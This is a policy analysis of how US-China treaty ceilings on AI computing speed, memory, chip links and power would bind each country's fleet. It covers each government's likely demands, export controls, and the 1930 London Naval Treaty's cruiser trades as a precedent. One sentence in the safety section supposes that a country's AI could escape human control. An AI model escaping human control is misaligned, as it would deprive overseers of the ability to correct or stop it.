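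The 2028 figures depend on Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI expects it to be between one and two times as fast as Rubin, and its memory size isn't settled. If the chip were twice as fast as Rubin and had the terabyte of memory first planned, Nvidia's lead in speed per gigabyte would be about 4 times. If it were no faster than Rubin and had 192 GB, the lead would be about 11 times. The direction of change since 2026 is the same in both cases, but a treaty that relied on the figure of 9 could be off by about half.

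Epoch AI also assumes that memory remains Huawei's bottleneck through 2028. If Huawei ran short of logic dies or packaging first, it would make fewer chips than projected, and a memory ceiling would take longer to bind. However, Huawei's next chip is ahead of schedule. 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* that Huawei expects the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, with twice the speed of the 950DT. McGuire had expected it at the end of 2027.

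### How designers would respond

Designers who face several ceilings do best to build chips that use each resource in proportion to its ceiling, so that they reach all the ceilings at about the same time. To match the United States under the ceilings of 100 NVL72 racks, Huawei would have to redesign the CloudMatrix to use 55% less memory, 28% less link speed and 57% less power for each PFLOP/s.

Huawei can easily reduce memory and links by fitting fewer memory stacks and optical modules, but these changes alone would achieve very little. If Huawei halved the memory and cut the links by a third without saving power, China would still stop at 26 systems and a 43% share. Even if the optical modules used no power, China's share would rise only to about 49%, so most of the power saving would have to come from the chips.

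If power were the only ceiling, Huawei could also respond by running more chips at a lower speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing each chip by 20% saved 35% of its power. China could then run 40 CloudMatrix systems, and its share of the American speed would rise from 43% to 53%. But 40 systems need far more memory than the treaty allows. The memory ceiling would limit China to 27 of these slower systems, and its share would fall to 36%, below the original 43%. The memory ceiling therefore takes away China's best response to the power ceiling, even though power, not memory, was the limiting factor in the original calculation.

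Huawei's next system would do better under a link ceiling. Each 960DT does 2 PFLOP/s at FP8 and has about 1.1 TB/s of link speed, which is 40% less link speed per unit of computing than the 950DT has in an Atlas cabinet. If links limited the fleet, a Chinese fleet of 960s under the Rubin-sized ceilings would have 16% of the American FP8 speed instead of 9%. Power could well limit it sooner, even though *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) reports that the system's new optical parts reduce the links' power use.

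Huawei could also copy Nvidia and put less memory beside each unit of computing. Epoch AI points out that this would take more logic per chip, so Huawei might run short of SMIC's wafers instead of memory. A memory ceiling would therefore push Huawei to use more of these wafers, the resource that export controls have made hardest for China to expand.

Under the ceilings of 100 CloudMatrix systems, American designers would instead have no speed to spare but room to increase everything else. Each of the 167 racks could have 29.5 TB of memory instead of 13.4, links 39% faster, and more than twice the power. Nvidia's B300 already uses some of that extra memory. Extra memory and faster links raise utilisation, so the initial tie would probably become an American lead.

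### Changing the assumptions

All of these shares compare rated speeds. In a company speech reported by 李, Huawei said its interconnect had raised utilisation on clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. If American operators achieved 40%, China's 43% share of rated speed would fall to 22% in useful training at the old utilisation and 38% at the new one. Software could therefore matter more to China than the power ceiling does in the CloudMatrix example, where removing the ceiling gained two percentage points. But the improvement is Huawei's own claim and may not carry over to other companies' models.

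The number format makes about as much difference. Epoch AI explains that the choice of format usually matters little, but Rubin is an exception, which is why China's share under the Rubin-sized ceilings is 22% at BF16 and 9% at FP8. In the older comparison, China's share falls from 43% to 21% if the NVL72 runs at FP4 and the CloudMatrix at INT8.

The contrast between the two countries would be smaller if China used a mixed fleet. If half of China's computing speed came from Nvidia systems as efficient as the NVL72 and half from the CloudMatrix, power would still be the first limit China reached under the ceilings of 100 NVL72 racks, but it would reach that limit at 60% of the American speed instead of 43%. The smuggled chips in China's fleet are probably older and less efficient than the NVL72, so the true figure for a half-and-half fleet would be lower.

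The American fleet is also a mix of different chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia at over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the number of Google chips is growing especially fast. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s, more than twice the computing power Huawei will produce in the whole year. Adding Google's chips to Nvidia's output would raise the American total and so lower the percentages at which an equal ceiling starts to bind China.

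Inference is harder to fit into the calculation because no single number describes it well. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that combines speed, memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, while eight-bit computing speed grew only 2.6 times. A ceiling on speed would have missed much of that growth. Ceilings on memory and links between chips would have caught more of it, but China also uses up its allowance under those ceilings fastest for each unit of speed.

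## What each government would ask for

Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a limit on computing speed, memory, links or power. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, but their agreements on AI concern dialogue, incidents and human control. Outsiders therefore have to infer what each country would want from a hardware treaty. The best clues are how its chips balance these four properties and its record on export controls.

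### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In May the two leaders agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Their September meeting in Washington produced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

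The Chinese government's account of the September meeting uses the term AI and commits the two countries to continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two accounts and finds that neither describes any verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidental escalation less likely, rather than as arms control.

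Trump had ruled out more before the talks. He wrote of AI that day, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Eight weeks later, on November 19, the leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

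*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is the official Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for lasting human control, and Trump lists super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account contains nothing about guardrails or hardware. The "minimum guardrails" probably amount to the principle of human control, which the two countries had already accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024.

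Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with chip controls still unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Stated positions on global rules and on chips

American officials reject international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

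Chinese officials speak more warmly of cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' remarks in Shenzhen. China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But its general support for safety does not commit it to limiting any hardware, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

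On chips the roles are reversed, since Washington limits hardware and Beijing objects. The American government already applies something like a pair of caps to the chips China may buy. Under a policy from January 2026, the Commerce Department considers licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, but the B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

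On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department announced a further rule. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, 222 B300s or 86 Rubins. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

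China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said such practices depart from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### What Washington would want

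The United States would probably prefer no treaty. American companies hold roughly five to nine times as much computing power as China, and Nvidia's annual output is 26 times Huawei's, so the American lead should grow if there are no limits. Even a treaty that froze today's ratio would leave the United States with a smaller lead than it expects to have without one. American officials would negotiate only if they feared something more than a smaller lead, or if they expected China to catch up.

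If the two governments did negotiate, they would care most about the level of the ceilings. Equal national ceilings low enough to constrain either country would constrain the United States first. Washington would therefore want each country's ceilings set at what that country already has. It could then ask for tight limits on the quantities that Huawei's machines use heavily.

**Power** is the most obvious of these. For the same rated speed, Huawei's newest system needs at least four times as much power as Nvidia's. Under a freeze, only American operators would gain eight-bit speed by upgrading to the newest systems. A limit on gigabytes of memory would work similarly, though it would matter more in a few years, when Chinese factories can supply more memory.

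A limit on the number of chips would favour the side with the fastest ones. With the number frozen, each side could add computing power only by replacing old chips with faster ones. A Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100 it would replace, while Huawei's upcoming 960DT is only about a quarter faster than the 910C.

Washington would also like a limit on the size of scale-up domains, set above the 72 chips in an Nvidia rack and well below the 1,024 in an Atlas 950. It would want a generous limit on total computing speed, where American chips do best.

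Power is also the weakest item on this list. Nvidia's output for 2026 needs about 13 gigawatts, while the whole American fleet used perhaps seven at the start of the year. A freeze on power would stop most of the data centres that American companies are now building. Negotiators might still accept a freeze if China lost more, but the companies would have no reason to.

### What Beijing would want

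Equal national limits, with the strictest on speed, would suit Beijing best because a cap that forced American companies to switch off chips could still leave China room to grow.

Beijing could present equal ceilings as fair. Xi describes the relationship he wants as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and the White House has used similar words. But the two governments can read the same words differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) shows that they did so with "strategic stability" in May. Washington could answer that reciprocity means equal percentage cuts, which would preserve its lead.

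A limit on the speed of a single chip would help China further. Beijing could propose that both countries adopt Washington's January export threshold of 21,000 TPP as the maximum for any chip they install. This would rule out every Blackwell and Rubin but allow the H200 and every Ascend through the 960DT. American companies could reach the same total speed by installing more of the slower chips, but they would need more memory, links and power, as Huawei's customers do now. Beijing would be less keen on the January policy's bandwidth threshold, because the 950DT already reaches 62% of it, compared with only 38% of the TPP threshold.

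Beijing would ask for loose limits on power and interconnect, since tight limits on either would stop Huawei from making up for weak chips by connecting many of them.

China's position on memory is harder to guess. A high limit that doesn't constrain China today could start to do so by about 2030, so a far-sighted negotiator would resist a permanently fixed limit in gigabytes, or ask for a limit that rises over time.

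Beijing might also accept less than equality. If it expected the American lead to widen every year without a treaty, even a freeze that left the United States seven times ahead could look attractive.

| Term | Washington's likely preference | Beijing's likely preference |
|---|---|---|
| National levels | Frozen at present holdings | Equal |
| Total speed | Generous, counted at BF16 | Tight, counted at each chip's fastest format |
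| Speed of one chip | No limit | Limit near the H200's |
| Number of chips | Tight | No limit |
| Memory | Tight, in gigabytes of all fast memory | Generous, covering HBM only or counted in TB/s |
| Size of a scale-up domain | Tight, but above 72 chips | No limit |
| Total link speed | Tight | Generous |
| Power | Tight, metered at the rack | Generous, by chip rating |
| Export controls | Kept out of the treaty | Relief written into the treaty |

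*These preferences are inferences from each side's hardware and stated policy. Neither government has published them.*

### Export controls as bargaining material

Beijing would almost certainly ask for relief from export controls, but some kinds of relief would matter much more than others. The most visible kind is access to finished chips. The three million H200s in McGuire's scenario would more than double the Chinese fleet. But Beijing may care more about being allowed to buy H200s than about getting them, since Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" for the chip, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own.

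Memory could be worth more. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it could produce about eleven times the computing power it could with Chinese HBM alone. Access to foreign chip factories would also help. The November rule makes it harder for factories to accept orders for advanced chips from designers that Washington has not approved.

Relief would also change what Beijing wanted from the rest of the treaty. A Chinese fleet built from imported Nvidia chips would use power and memory in the same proportions as the American fleet, so tight limits on power and memory would hurt China much less. More HBM for Huawei's own chips would make limits on power and links hurt China more, because it would reach them sooner.

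Beijing may not trust such relief, because the United States has reversed its export policy several times in two years. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have set licence tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The November rule then tightened access again. The United States could also reverse a concession, and China could not easily recover computing capacity that it had agreed not to build. Beijing therefore has good reason to want any relief written into the treaty itself.

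Several American experts want to keep export controls out of safety talks with China. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models. McGuire favours much tougher controls, but agrees that the safety dialogue should not cover them. Trump seems less strict about the separation, and already uses export controls as bargaining material by timing enforcement to protect the relationship with China. According to CNN reporting relayed in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), he defended the Commerce Department's delay in acting against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the grounds that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China".

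### The same contest, fought through definitions

Negotiators could agree on every number in a treaty and still disagree about what the numbers measure.

**Precision.** Washington would want to count speed at BF16, where a Rubin is 8 times as fast as an Ascend 950. Beijing would want to count each chip's fastest format, where the ratio is 17.5. The ratio is also 17.5 by TPP, the measure in US export rules, so American officials would have to explain why they use TPP to limit China's purchases but reject it for limiting their own fleet. They could argue that four-bit arithmetic is still unproven for frontier training, but most of Rubin's advantage already appears at eight bits, which developers do use for training.

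**Memory.** Beijing would gain from a ceiling on HBM alone, preferably defined by the industry's published standards, because such a limit would probably not cover more than half the memory in Huawei's 2026 output. Washington would want to count all fast memory beside a chip. It could cite the January policy as a precedent, since that policy refers to DRAM, which includes both HBM and the cheaper LPDDR. But the policy measures bandwidth, which Beijing would like, because a treaty limit on bandwidth (in terabytes per second) would constrain China much less than one on capacity (in gigabytes).

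**Power.** Huawei's systems use a larger share of their power to connect chips than Nvidia's do, so Beijing would prefer to count only the chips, by adding up their makers' power ratings. Washington would prefer to meter whole racks, including switches and optical modules. This choice matters less than the choice about precision, because most of the extra power Huawei's systems use probably goes into the chips themselves.

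**Base year.** If the treaty froze fleets at their size on a given date, the choice of date would change the limits by millions of chips. At the end of 2025 the American lead was about 7 to 1, counting the middle estimate for smuggled chips. If American companies buy 71% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same as their share of the world's chips, and China adds all of Huawei's, the lead would grow to about 10 to 1 by the end of 2026, even without counting Google's new chips. Beijing would therefore want an early date for a limit on speed, but it would want a late date for a limit on memory because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink by 2028.

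Under a freeze, China would also have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips, which may make up a third of its computing power. Declaring them would confirm years of violations of American law. If China left them out, its ceiling would be lower by that share, and it would have to hide or scrap them.

**Location, owner or user.** *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The chips in Malaysia are Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user, so a treaty between China and the United States would count them only if its rule were based on the user. The November rule takes this approach by looking at the customer's ultimate parent, so Washington would probably propose the same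 approach for a treaty.

The same rule would count against American companies too. Nscale, a British company, plans to provide Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300 chips, some of it in Europe, according to Fudan University. Those chips would amount to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Counting by user would add them to the American total, while counting by location would leave out any outside the United States. Washington would ideally count Chinese companies' chips by user and American companies' chips by location, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept that.

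Beijing's best choice depends on how much its companies rent abroad. If the November rule works, they will rent less, and the dispute will matter less to China.

### Interests inside each country

The analysis so far treats each country as a single negotiator with one kind of chip. Real delegations would hear from companies and ministries that want different things, and would probably drop some of the preferences above.

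The limit on domain size is the clearest American example, because it would break up Google's TPU pods as well as Huawei's large systems. Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's roughly 1,000 CloudMatrix systems amount to about 300,000 if all are full size. Even if only a quarter of Google's TPU capacity were in pods above the limit, the treaty would break up about three times as much American computing as Chinese.

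American negotiators could try to spare Google by defining a domain as a group of chips in which any one can reach any other at full speed. That definition would still cover the CloudMatrix, but it might exempt much of Huawei's newer Atlas 950, which has a hierarchy of links, along with the TPU pods. Nvidia would also object once it began selling the largest version of Rubin Ultra. A tight limit on domain size therefore seems the American demand most likely to be dropped before talks began.

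The administration is divided too. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for the November rule, while the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick resisted it for some time. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump attributed the disagreement to one man wanting to be friendly with China and the other wanting a fight. Officials who disagree this much about selling chips would surely also disagree about offering export relief in a treaty.

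Congress could block that offer anyway. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China.

In China the main division is between Huawei and the companies that would rather use Nvidia. Internet companies with large Nvidia fleets would gain from access to newer American chips, at home or through foreign data centres, and a limit on speed per chip would deny them those chips. They also need a generous power ceiling less than Huawei does, because their hardware uses less power for the same speed.

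Huawei's interests are nearly the opposite. It would gain from a limit on speed per chip, and export controls on finished chips protect it from its strongest competitor. It needs relief from the controls on memory and manufacturing. Chinese companies could therefore unite in public behind a demand for "relief from export controls" while disagreeing about which controls should be lifted first.

Beijing's recent choices suggest that it would side with Huawei. Officials have discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips, and several local governments offer cheap electricity only to data centres that use Chinese chips. Chinese commentators also expect more American curbs to speed up self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Weak demand for the H200 also suggests this, though it could mean that Chinese companies are waiting for something better or already rent faster chips abroad.

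### If safety or verification came first

All of this assumes that each government mainly wants to end up ahead of the other. Some people who work on AI agreements think that is the wrong starting point. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence too early. If either country's AI could escape human control, a few percentage points of relative speed would matter much less than whether the limits worked. A government that believed this would set ceilings based on what inspectors could reliably check and how much computing was dangerous.

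There is some evidence that such fears matter. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the September agenda. McGuire wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can, but still favours safety agreements that would put "modest constraints" on American capabilities as well as limits on China's.

MacCarthy and Schonander think even this goes too far for now. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side giving anything up in return for the other's restraint. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement in which each country affirmed human control of nuclear weapons because it thought this wise for its own reasons.

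Hardware ceilings don't fit that model well. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons is worth doing whatever the other country does, but a country that capped its own computing power while its rival kept building would steadily lose ground. It would therefore want a firm commitment from the other side and a way to check it. So far, American officials have also treated their lead as a source of safety. Bessent's argument about dangerous Chinese models is an argument for staying ahead, and a government that believes it will see keeping its lead as part of staying safe.

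Putting verification first would settle some of the disputes by ruling out a ceiling on achieved speed and favouring simple units. But power and the number of chips are the easiest quantities to check, and Washington would want tight limits on both for reasons other than verification. Beijing could reply that inspectors can use the same chip count to calculate total speed at any precision, with no extra inspections. Both proposals would be verifiable, so the choice between them would again depend on relative advantage.

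Each government would also have to accept the inspections. Kratsios has rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI, and his colleagues might see an international inspectorate as one. The Fudan article, which is an academic view, not official policy, objects that American checks inside foreign data centres would challenge the host country's sovereignty. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to inspections at home, particularly at sites that hold smuggled chips.

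## How the two sides could trade one ceiling against another

Suppose both countries accept ceilings just high enough for 100 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The power ceiling would then limit China's CloudMatrix systems to 43% of the American speed. If China negotiated a 10% higher power ceiling, the first half of the increase would give it 5% more computing, but the second half would give it nothing because its fleet would have reached the memory ceiling. To grow by the full 10%, China would need 10% more power and about 5% more memory, but not a higher speed ceiling.

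A delegation can therefore use shadow prices to identify which ceilings to ask to raise (the one that binds and the one that would bind next) and which allowances it can give up. If each country had its own allowances, China could give up 57% of its speed allowance and 40% of its link allowance without switching off any chips.

Washington should not concede much in return for that offer, because it would remove only capacity that China wasn't using. The offer would still give Washington some insurance against more efficient Chinese hardware. If Huawei later halved the power and memory its systems need per PFLOP/s, China's share could rise from 43% to 72% under the original allowances, but it would stay at 43% if China had given up its spare speed allowance.

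Lowering a ceiling can also matter much more than raising it. The American fleet gains nothing if a single ceiling rises, but it loses 10% of its speed if any one ceiling falls by 10%. The next table shows what each country would lose if negotiators cut a single shared ceiling by 10%. "The Chinese mix" refers to ceilings that fit 100 CloudMatrix systems.

| Ceiling cut by 10% | American mix: US loss | American mix: China's loss | Chinese mix: US loss | Chinese mix: China's loss |
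|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10% | none | 10% | 10% |
| Links | 10% | none | none | 10% |
| Memory | 10% | 5% | none | 10% |
| Power | 10% | 10% | none | 10% |

### Three packages

**Common ceilings at the American mix** favour the United States, which gets more than twice China's speed. But they also make it easy for China to propose a lower speed ceiling next. That would slow only the United States until the cut reached 57%, at which point the two countries' speeds would be equal.

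Setting the same ceilings for both sides at the Chinese mix favours China, which gets equal speed and more memory bandwidth. Washington would ask for a higher speed ceiling. American computing would rise in proportion to that ceiling until links became the limit at a 39% increase, while China would gain nothing. Washington could also propose a lower power ceiling. A 57% cut would not affect the American fleet but would reduce China to 43% of the American speed.

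Negotiators could therefore make either package nearly the same as the other by changing ceilings that barely constrain one side. A delegation that ignored a ceiling because it didn't constrain its own fleet could lose most of what it had won elsewhere.

**Different numbers for each country** would avoid this problem. If the United States' ceilings matched 100 NVL72 racks and China's matched 60 CloudMatrix systems, each country would have 18,000 PFLOP/s at BF16. Every ceiling would bind both countries, so neither could propose a cut that hurt only the other. Negotiators could scale all of one country's ceilings up or down to get any ratio of computing speed they wanted. This would be politically difficult, because an American president would have to defend to Congress a deal that allowed China more than twice as much power and memory as the United States for the same speed.

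The countries could also start with equal ceilings and reach different ones by trading. Suppose each is allowed 18,000 PFLOP/s of computing speed and 25 megawatts of power, with enough memory and links for 60 CloudMatrix systems. The United States would reach its speed ceiling first, with 10.5 megawatts to spare. China would reach its power ceiling first, at 13,400 PFLOP/s, leaving 4,600 PFLOP/s of its allowance unused. The United States could give China 3.7 megawatts in return for 2,600 PFLOP/s.

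| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| American speed | 18,000 PFLOP/s | 20,600 PFLOP/s |
| Chinese speed | 13,400 PFLOP/s | 15,400 PFLOP/s |

Both fleets grow by about 15%, and the ratio between them stays the same. The swap works because each fleet is limited by a different ceiling. No such swap is possible at the American or the Chinese mix, because one side is using all its allowances and would have to shrink its fleet to give any up.

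But the swap raises total computing by 15%, so governments that wanted less computing would do better to cancel the unused allowances than to trade them. A government that cared only about its lead would gain nothing from this swap and would reject any other that helped its rival more than itself.

### The cruiser dispute

Britain and the United States had a similar argument in the 1920s over cruisers, which were fast warships, smaller than battleships, that scouted for the fleet and protected merchant shipping. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and to guns with an eight-inch bore, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. According to a history published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, this gap led to a building race.

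The American and British navies wanted different ships. The United States had few bases in the western Pacific, and the Washington treaty stopped it from fortifying more. Its admirals therefore wanted large cruisers with eight-inch guns and a range of at least 10,000 nautical miles. Britain had bases all over the world and long trade routes to guard, so it wanted many smaller cruisers with six-inch guns.

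The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927. The Americans proposed a single limit on each country's total cruiser tonnage, at first 250,000 to 300,000 tons and at most 400,000. The British said they needed 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, reports Admiral Jellicoe's argument that the battle fleet needed 25, which left 45 to protect trade. About 12 of those would be refitting or refuelling at any time, and the rest would provide one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network.

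The Americans proposed the same tonnage limit for both countries, based on the American mix of heavy and light cruisers. Under that limit, 15 heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each would have left Britain 250,000 tons for its 55 light ones, or about 4,500 tons each, but Britain wanted to build new ones of up to 7,500 tons. Britain's own total came to about 600,000 tons, twice what the Americans had first offered. The conference broke up in August without a treaty. The Spectator (1927) blamed the American delegation for refusing to give up a formula that left out Britain's need for patrol ships.

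Britain's secrecy about its cruiser numbers made the disagreement worse. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, describes how Jones, the American navy's leading expert on arms limits, visited London twice before the conference. British officials assured him that they accepted equality and hinted that they would need many cruisers, but gave no number. When Jones learned the total at Geneva, he felt misled. Lord Cecil, a British delegate, thought the secrecy was a mistake because it had made the Americans suspicious before talks began.

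### A yardstick for ships

In a speech in April 1929, Hugh Gibson, the chief American disarmament negotiator, suggested that experts could convert each ship into "equivalent tonnage" using its size, age and guns, because tonnage alone was a poor measure. The proposed formula became known as the yardstick. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1929) reproduces the speech and President Hoover's remark the next day that tonnage "does not represent the fighting strength of ships".

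Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, proposed a way to compare cruisers in a July 1929 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, published by the Office of the Historian. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns would be the standard, as the H100 is for AI chips today. Other cruisers would count for less, depending on their age and guns. Stimson proposed leaving out armour and speed because he thought they depended on the other factors.

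The negotiators still had to agree on the discounts, and even the Americans disagreed among themselves. Jones valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch gun, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60% of a new one, while the General Board, the navy's panel of senior advisers, said 50%. A twenty-year-old light cruiser of 7,500 tons would have counted as 4,320 tons by Jones's figures and 3,600 with the Board's discount for age. Another admiral, Andrew Long, had written a few months earlier that a 10,000-ton cruiser with six-inch guns would have no chance against one with eight-inch guns.

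Jones's gun factor made one large new cruiser worth about 1.4 new light ones of 7,500 tons. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, thought it was worth between 2.5 and 4.5. Each man's estimate suited his own country, because a higher ratio meant fewer large American cruisers for each British light cruiser.

MacDonald at first considered the formula essential. "We can do little now without the yardstick," he wrote to the Americans that summer, in a message held by the Office of the Historian. Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, was more doubtful, and says in Papers Past's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* that he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on one. He was probably right, though the governments never tested his prediction. Hoover and Stimson backed away from the idea, partly because they feared that technical arguments would take over the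 talks, and in February 1930 the American and British delegations agreed that a yardstick was impossible.

Their private talks had meanwhile achieved a good deal without one. Britain had cut its demand from 70 cruisers to 50, although it had called 70 an absolute minimum two years earlier. In November 1929 Dawes said the two countries were only 30,000 tons of cruisers apart, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). Politicians led these talks instead of admirals. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* describes this as the lesson governments drew from Geneva, where technical specialists had failed to agree.

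### The bargain of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers by gun size and gave each country a separate limit for each kind. These terms come from the treaty's text, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
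| Largest number of these cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The Spectator summed up the emerging deal as a trade in which Britain let the Americans have more heavy cruisers and the Americans accepted a larger British total.

The United States got 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain got 48,700 more tons of light ones, which implies an exchange rate of 1.47 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy. Another clause let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. A heavy cruiser was 10,000 tons, so this clause set the rate at 1.52 to 1.

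The odd number comes from matching the American cruiser fleet to the British one. If the United States made all three swaps, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, the same as Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers in all, two tons less than the British limit. So although the negotiators had given up on measuring the fighting strength of every ship, they could still agree on a rate for exchanging one kind of ship for another.

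They also used timing to narrow a gap with Japan, which wanted 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers but had a limit of only 60% of the American one. The United States planned to have just 15 of its 18 ships by 1935, and the treaty barred it from completing the other three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan's limit was 72% of the tonnage of those first 15 ships, so Japan could have the ratio it wanted for most of the treaty's term, while the Americans kept their right to the larger fleet.

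### From cruisers to chips

Two parts of this method would suit a hardware treaty. Negotiators could give each country its own set of ceilings, without a single formula for comparing an Ascend chip with a Rubin chip. They could then set exchange rates for a few limited swaps, such as how much speed allowance China must give up for each extra megawatt. Both governments would have to accept these rates, but negotiators would not have to prove that the rates measured anything.

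Lord Lee, who had run the British navy at the time of the Washington conference, argued in 1927 that Britain could safely grant the Americans equality on paper because they would probably not build up to it. The United States might likewise offer China equal ceilings so high that China could not reach them for years. But such ceilings would hardly restrain the United States either, and it would come to regret the offer if Chinese production grew faster than expected.

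The exchange rates would not last as long as they did for ships, because chips change much faster. Under the 1930 treaty, navies generally had to keep a cruiser for 16 or 20 years before replacing it, so a rate agreed in 1930 could stay reasonable until the treaty expired in 1936. A rate based on the B300's FP8 speed would already be wrong by a factor of almost four for Rubin, the next generation of chips.

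Chips are also harder to count than warships. The treaty limited the three countries to a total of 45 heavy cruisers, and a shipyard could hardly hide one. A treaty on AI hardware would cover millions of chips, some of them smuggled.

Even ships caused trouble over definitions. At Geneva the British revealed that they had been measuring their battleships in "legend" tons, not the treaty's standard tons. Braisted writes that the British fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons, and that the ratio of British, American and Japanese battleships was closer to 6:5:3 than to the intended 5:5:3. Within weeks of signing the London treaty, the American government asked Japan and Britain to confirm in writing that a country could replace an old light cruiser only with another light one, because the word "category" in the treaty had left this unclear.

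Gun size also didn't reflect some improvements. Fanning explains that American officers misunderstood each other when they argued about the six-inch gun because some meant the existing model and others meant a new one that fired much faster. A limit based on bore width would have treated both the same, much as a software improvement would leave a chip's rated speed unchanged.

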